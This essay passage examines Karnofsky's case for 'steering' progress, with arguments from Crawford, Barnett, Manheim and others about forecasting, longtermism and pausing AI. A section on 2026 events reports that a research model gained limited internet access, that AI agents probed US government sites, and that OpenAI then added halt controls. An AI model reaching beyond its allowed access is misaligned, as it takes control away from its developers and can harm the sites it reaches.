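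Even with perfect grading, we couldn't tell whether a 45% success rate is good without knowing how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, according to Luu, mostly by betting against people who expected something wild. Predicting near-certain events would produce an equally good record. A 45% success rate would be terrible for predictions that safe, but astonishing for claims that informed people at the time gave a one-in-twenty chance. Arb rated the predictions' difficulty to account for this, but its graders already knew how things had turned out, and it's hard to remember how strange a phone you could read on would have seemed in 1964. A better test would compare each prediction with what sceptics were saying at the time.

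A hit rate also doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. A 2002 study judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's well-known book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, thought the pair had presented their forecasts as 90–95% certain and were therefore grossly overconfident. Karnofsky takes some comfort from the result, because it suggests that people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right even if they exaggerate that chance. Overconfidence still matters for steering, because a captain who thinks a chart is nearly always right, when it is right about half the time, may hit a reef he could have avoided by slowing down and posting a lookout.

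Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than the novelists because they survey experts, spend thousands of hours on their reports and practise putting probabilities on their beliefs. Luu doubts that these habits help much without deep knowledge of the subject. In one of the reports Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how far the price of computing fell, and Luu complained that the estimate of that fall came from someone who wasn't an expert on computer hardware. Luu's objection is to the precision of the forecast, and it doesn't show that transformative AI was unlikely.

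Language models may at least make the grading less laborious. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used them to find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Of the ten that matched predictions in Arb's list, seven received the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' generally harsher marks closer to Arb's, so the agreement isn't independent support for Arb's standards.

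These scores measure whether people foresaw something, but steering also requires them to change what happens. Asimov was right about phone screens, but it's hard to say what anyone in 1964 should have done about them. A strict grader could also mark a warning wrong because people acted on it. If a warning about the ozone layer leads governments to ban the gases responsible, the predicted disaster never arrives. Measuring what the ban achieved requires knowing what would have happened without it. Economists studying Napoleon's reforms could make comparisons with a neighboring principality, but researchers have no second ozone layer to compare with ours.

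## Why Karnofsky puts steering first for advanced AI

Karnofsky thinks steering has a poor record, but he also thinks it is worth more now than it used to be. In Cold Takes he reconciles these views by describing where the ship has been. In the past it was often out on the open sea, where nobody could see much of what lay ahead, so rowing worked better than steering. Now it is approaching obstacles that people can see. His argument goes roughly like this:

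1. People who tried to shape events decades ahead have few successes to show for it.
2. They had little success because the important events were too hard to foresee.
3. Climate change and advanced AI are easier to foresee. Both seem highly likely this century, with consequences so large that it makes sense to act in advance.
4. Today's long-range forecasters work more rigorously than earlier ones did.
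5. Few people think about the world this way, even though it has become more practical.
6. Steering therefore deserves much more effort than its record suggests.

Karnofsky's case for putting steering first depends almost entirely on whether people can foresee the effects of AI well enough to prepare for them. If they can't, the shortage of people working on steering is no reason to add more. Better forecasting strengthens his case and the middling record of past futurists weakens it, but he needs only a rough forecast, because people can act to avoid a danger without knowing its details.

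The argument would fail if advanced AI had only modest effects, or if it were so far off that nothing done in the 2020s could help. Both look much less likely than they did in 2021. Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of contributions to the company's codebase. According to Scientific American, Anthropic also said that AI systems might be close to designing their own successors with little human input.

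Karnofsky's explanation of the past failures is weaker. The Communists, his main example, had a theory of history and were sure they knew where it led, so they didn't think they were in a fog. If they failed because they trusted their plan too much, a clearer view of the future won't protect today's steerers from the same mistake.

### What longtermists want to do

Longtermists care so much about AI because a mistake might be permanent. Karnofsky thinks handling AI's arrival well could prevent bad results that last for the rest of time. The risk of permanent mistakes is also a reason to be cautious about sharply accelerating progress. Rowing has a good record at the speeds of the last two centuries, but that is little evidence of what would happen at ten times the speed.

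Differential technological development is a way to steer without stopping. A rowing boat turns when the people on one side pull harder, and a society might similarly change course by putting more effort into protective technologies than dangerous ones. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford, 2024), Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, points to security protocols for DNA synthesis machines, monitoring of wastewater for viruses, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. All of these would help against an engineered pandemic without requiring anyone to halt biological research.

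It is harder to know which technologies belong on which side. Collier recalls that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought people might have to build advanced AI faster to protect against self-replicating nanotechnology. Acting on this would have sped up the technology that now worries longtermists most. Jason Crawford, founder of the organisation The Roots of Progress, agrees that society can and should steer which technologies it creates. But he hears far more support for the idea in the abstract than analysis of particular fields, and he thinks that without such analysis it turns into general calls to slow down or stop.

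A commenter suggested to Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, that people could speed up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that general-purpose AI agents would do much more for health, because medical progress depends on an economy of factories, suppliers and hospitals. "Their utility is precisely what makes them risky", he wrote. If he is right, there may be no safe part of AI to speed up. People could still put more effort into computer security, protective equipment and tests for dangerous behaviour.

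### Getting round the obstacle

David Manheim doubts that seeing an obstacle is the hard part. He thinks Marx's fear that capitalism would leave all but the richest in poverty wasn't unreasonable, and that it might have come true without the labour movement. In his account, Communist states did their worst damage because they were certain about the solution. This is awkward for Karnofsky, because it means that steering can fail even when the people steering have seen a real danger.

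Manheim compares them with abolitionists and campaigners for women's rights, who also spotted something wrong but had narrow, concrete goals. He suggests that movements become more dangerous as their plans become broader and more theoretical. He admits that his sample is biased, since groups that misread the future tend to disappear. Abolishing slavery is also an odd example of a narrow goal, since it overturned the economies of whole regions. Concreteness may matter more than narrowness, because people could check whether a person was free but not whether a country was nearing a classless society.

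Manheim would rather longtermists promote pandemic preparedness than a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off its largest decisions until it had thought them through. He also considers it safer to oppose gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new and sometimes dangerous abilities, than to push for slower AI progress. He warns that someone who is sure AI can't end well might ignore signs that their own campaign is failing. Steerers can also waste effort by misjudging how much everyone else will do about a problem.

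Karnofsky can accept most of this, since he already wants longtermists to think harder about which interventions work. It still limits what his argument supports. Foreseeing powerful AI justifies looking for useful things to do, but each proposal needs its own evidence. Engineers can carry out and check a proposal like "Don't give a model in training access to the live internet", but not one like "Make sure the transition to AI goes well".

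### The case for going faster

Crawford published his own vehicle metaphor earlier in 2021, in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. People who worry about human extinction think the car is out of control and needs better steering before it accelerates. Crawford's own movement, which studies progress in order to promote it, thinks the car is already slowing down and puts steering second. Some other passengers are shouting to turn round, and a few are trying to grab the wheel. These groups clearly resemble Karnofsky's steerers, rowers, anchorers and mutineers, but Crawford doesn't use those categories in this post or in his later dialogue with Collier.

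Karnofsky and Crawford disagree about whether progress will continue without deliberate effort. Karnofsky expects the world to keep changing extraordinarily fast for decades whatever anyone does. Crawford thinks progress is fragile, because most inventive periods in history were brief and then died out. If he is right, a society that slows down to consider its direction may struggle to speed up again. That worry is serious for nuclear power or housing, but less convincing for AI in 2026, when the companies building it are themselves asking for ways to slow it down.

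One longtermist answered Crawford by distinguishing a road trip from a move to a new home. Tourists with a week's holiday lose a lot by driving slowly, but an emigrating family mainly needs to arrive. They estimated that a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of what the future could hold. Crawford worried that such reasoning could justify any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Several longtermists said they wouldn't go that far, and one thought AI safety researchers could lower the risk of catastrophe by about three percentage points, which isn't tiny. Crawford himself supported work on AI safety and even short moratoriums in particular fields.

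He still doubted that anyone can foresee or control the very long run. In *Asterisk* he said that people in his movement tend to refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier, who isn't a longtermist, agreed with him about the next million years but pointed out that most arguments about AI start from existing technologies and look ahead a few years or decades. Karnofsky needs only that much foresight to justify preparing, though his hope of improving the rest of time requires much more.

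Barnett also rejects forecasts over billions of years, and he too makes his case without Karnofsky's categories. He argues that an AI that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of its own, so the main loss would be the eight billion people now alive. He therefore weighs the risk of extinction against the lives that AI could save through better medicine. He would accept delaying AI by a year to cut that risk by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during the longer delay.

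By his rough numbers, delaying by a year means losing a little under 100 million lives, while lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million on average, so a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk by slightly more than a point. His figure of a billion lives looks high, since only about 60 million people a year die from all causes. With a lower figure, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the same delay. Anyone who also values future generations would accept longer delays.

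Barnett doubts that delay would lower the risk at all. He thinks planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. But people could learn from plane crashes because nearly everyone in the world survived each one and could investigate it. The same method works for AI only while its failures are small enough to recover from.

### Slowing down

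Larks argued that Karnofsky's reasons for steering also favour anchoring. A ship should probably slow down among icebergs or when mooring beside a larger ship, even if full speed was best on the open sea. Larks didn't consider this conclusive, and mentioned the opposing argument that moving through the dangerous period faster would make the world safer.

Karnofsky saw little need for more anchoring in most areas, "unless you count the 'caution' frame" for dealing with this century's biggest changes. But caution is hard to classify under his definitions, because anchoring means trying to stay put or go back, and a captain may slow down to find a channel forward through the ice.

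Under Karnofsky's definitions, supporting a pause in AI training can be either anchoring or steering, depending on the reason. Suppose a government orders every AI company to stop training new models for a year. A translator supports the order because she liked the world as it was in 2020 and would be glad if training never resumed. A safety researcher supports it because he needs the year to finish a method for detecting when a model is lying. The translator is anchoring and the researcher is steering. They will disagree if the method works by the end of the year, because he will then want training to resume.

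OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of certain frontier training runs before continuing them. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

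All this looks like steering, because OpenAI used the time for safety work and then carried on. It wasn't very far-sighted, since the model had already got out. Fixing the barriers around the model is also close to what Ezra Klein called maintenance. OpenAI acted earlier with another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It held that model back from release because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

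If this pause delayed all the benefits of AI by eleven days, then by Barnett's exchange rate it needed to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 3,000 to be worthwhile, though nobody knows whether it did.

### AI in politics

In 2021 Karnofsky thought that steering was usually absent from political debate and mostly independent of its divisions. It is harder to call steering absent now. Condon reported that by September 2026 lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down so that they could build safeguards, which is the safety researcher's reason for a pause rather than the translator's.

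Some of this pressure looks more like a reaction than steering in Karnofsky's sense. The safeguards were meant to stop AI agents from acting on their own, hacking websites and disclosing nonpublic information. OpenAI had already halted development that summer, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face raised fears that the industry was losing control.

President Trump took a rower's position in September, telling reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China. But Condon also reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that week to share information on the dangers of AI.

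### Karnofsky's views since 2021

Karnofsky has worked full time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards that increasingly capable models need. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His suspicion of the rowers therefore applies to him even more than it did in 2021.

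In that post he still assumed that scientific progress is usually good and worries about it usually overblown, but he made an exception for transformative AI. He wrote that if the choice were entirely his, the world would pause immediately. He was less sure about a partial pause. He thought one would be bad if it rested on executive orders the next president might overturn, was enforced patchily, and had no effect on progress in hardware or algorithms.

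By July 2025 he thought humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, though he put the chance of a good outcome at roughly even. He told Wiblin that many AI companies want to race, so they aren't all trapped in a race they wish they could leave. That makes an agreement to slow down much harder to reach.

Anthropic's earlier policy had led many people to think the company would stop unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky led the work on a new version, released on 24 February 2026, that removed this implied promise. Anthropic's main justification, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. Karnofsky also thought the old policy pressured staff to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous, because finding that it was could halt the company's work. The new policy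 requires public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Anthropic had broken a commitment that people had relied on.

Karnofsky wrote at the time that he didn't expect such a policy to make any leading AI company slow down significantly unilaterally. OpenAI's eleven days are little evidence against that prediction. But the political mood changed faster than he seems to have expected. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option of a temporary pause so that safety research could catch up, and by September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown.

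Karnofsky is still steering and still thinks advanced AI matters most, but his methods have become more modest. He now looks for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and he prefers goals a company can reach, such as making it harder to trick a model into helping with biological weapons. Manheim had recommended something similar, and Karnofsky reports that these concrete goals worked better at Anthropic than the daunting ones.

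His experience at Anthropic also complicates the claim that people can now see what lies ahead. In May 2025 the company strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. Although Karnofsky had foreseen dangerous AI years in advance, he couldn't tell whether it had arrived, and he concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single line at which everyone would know to stop.
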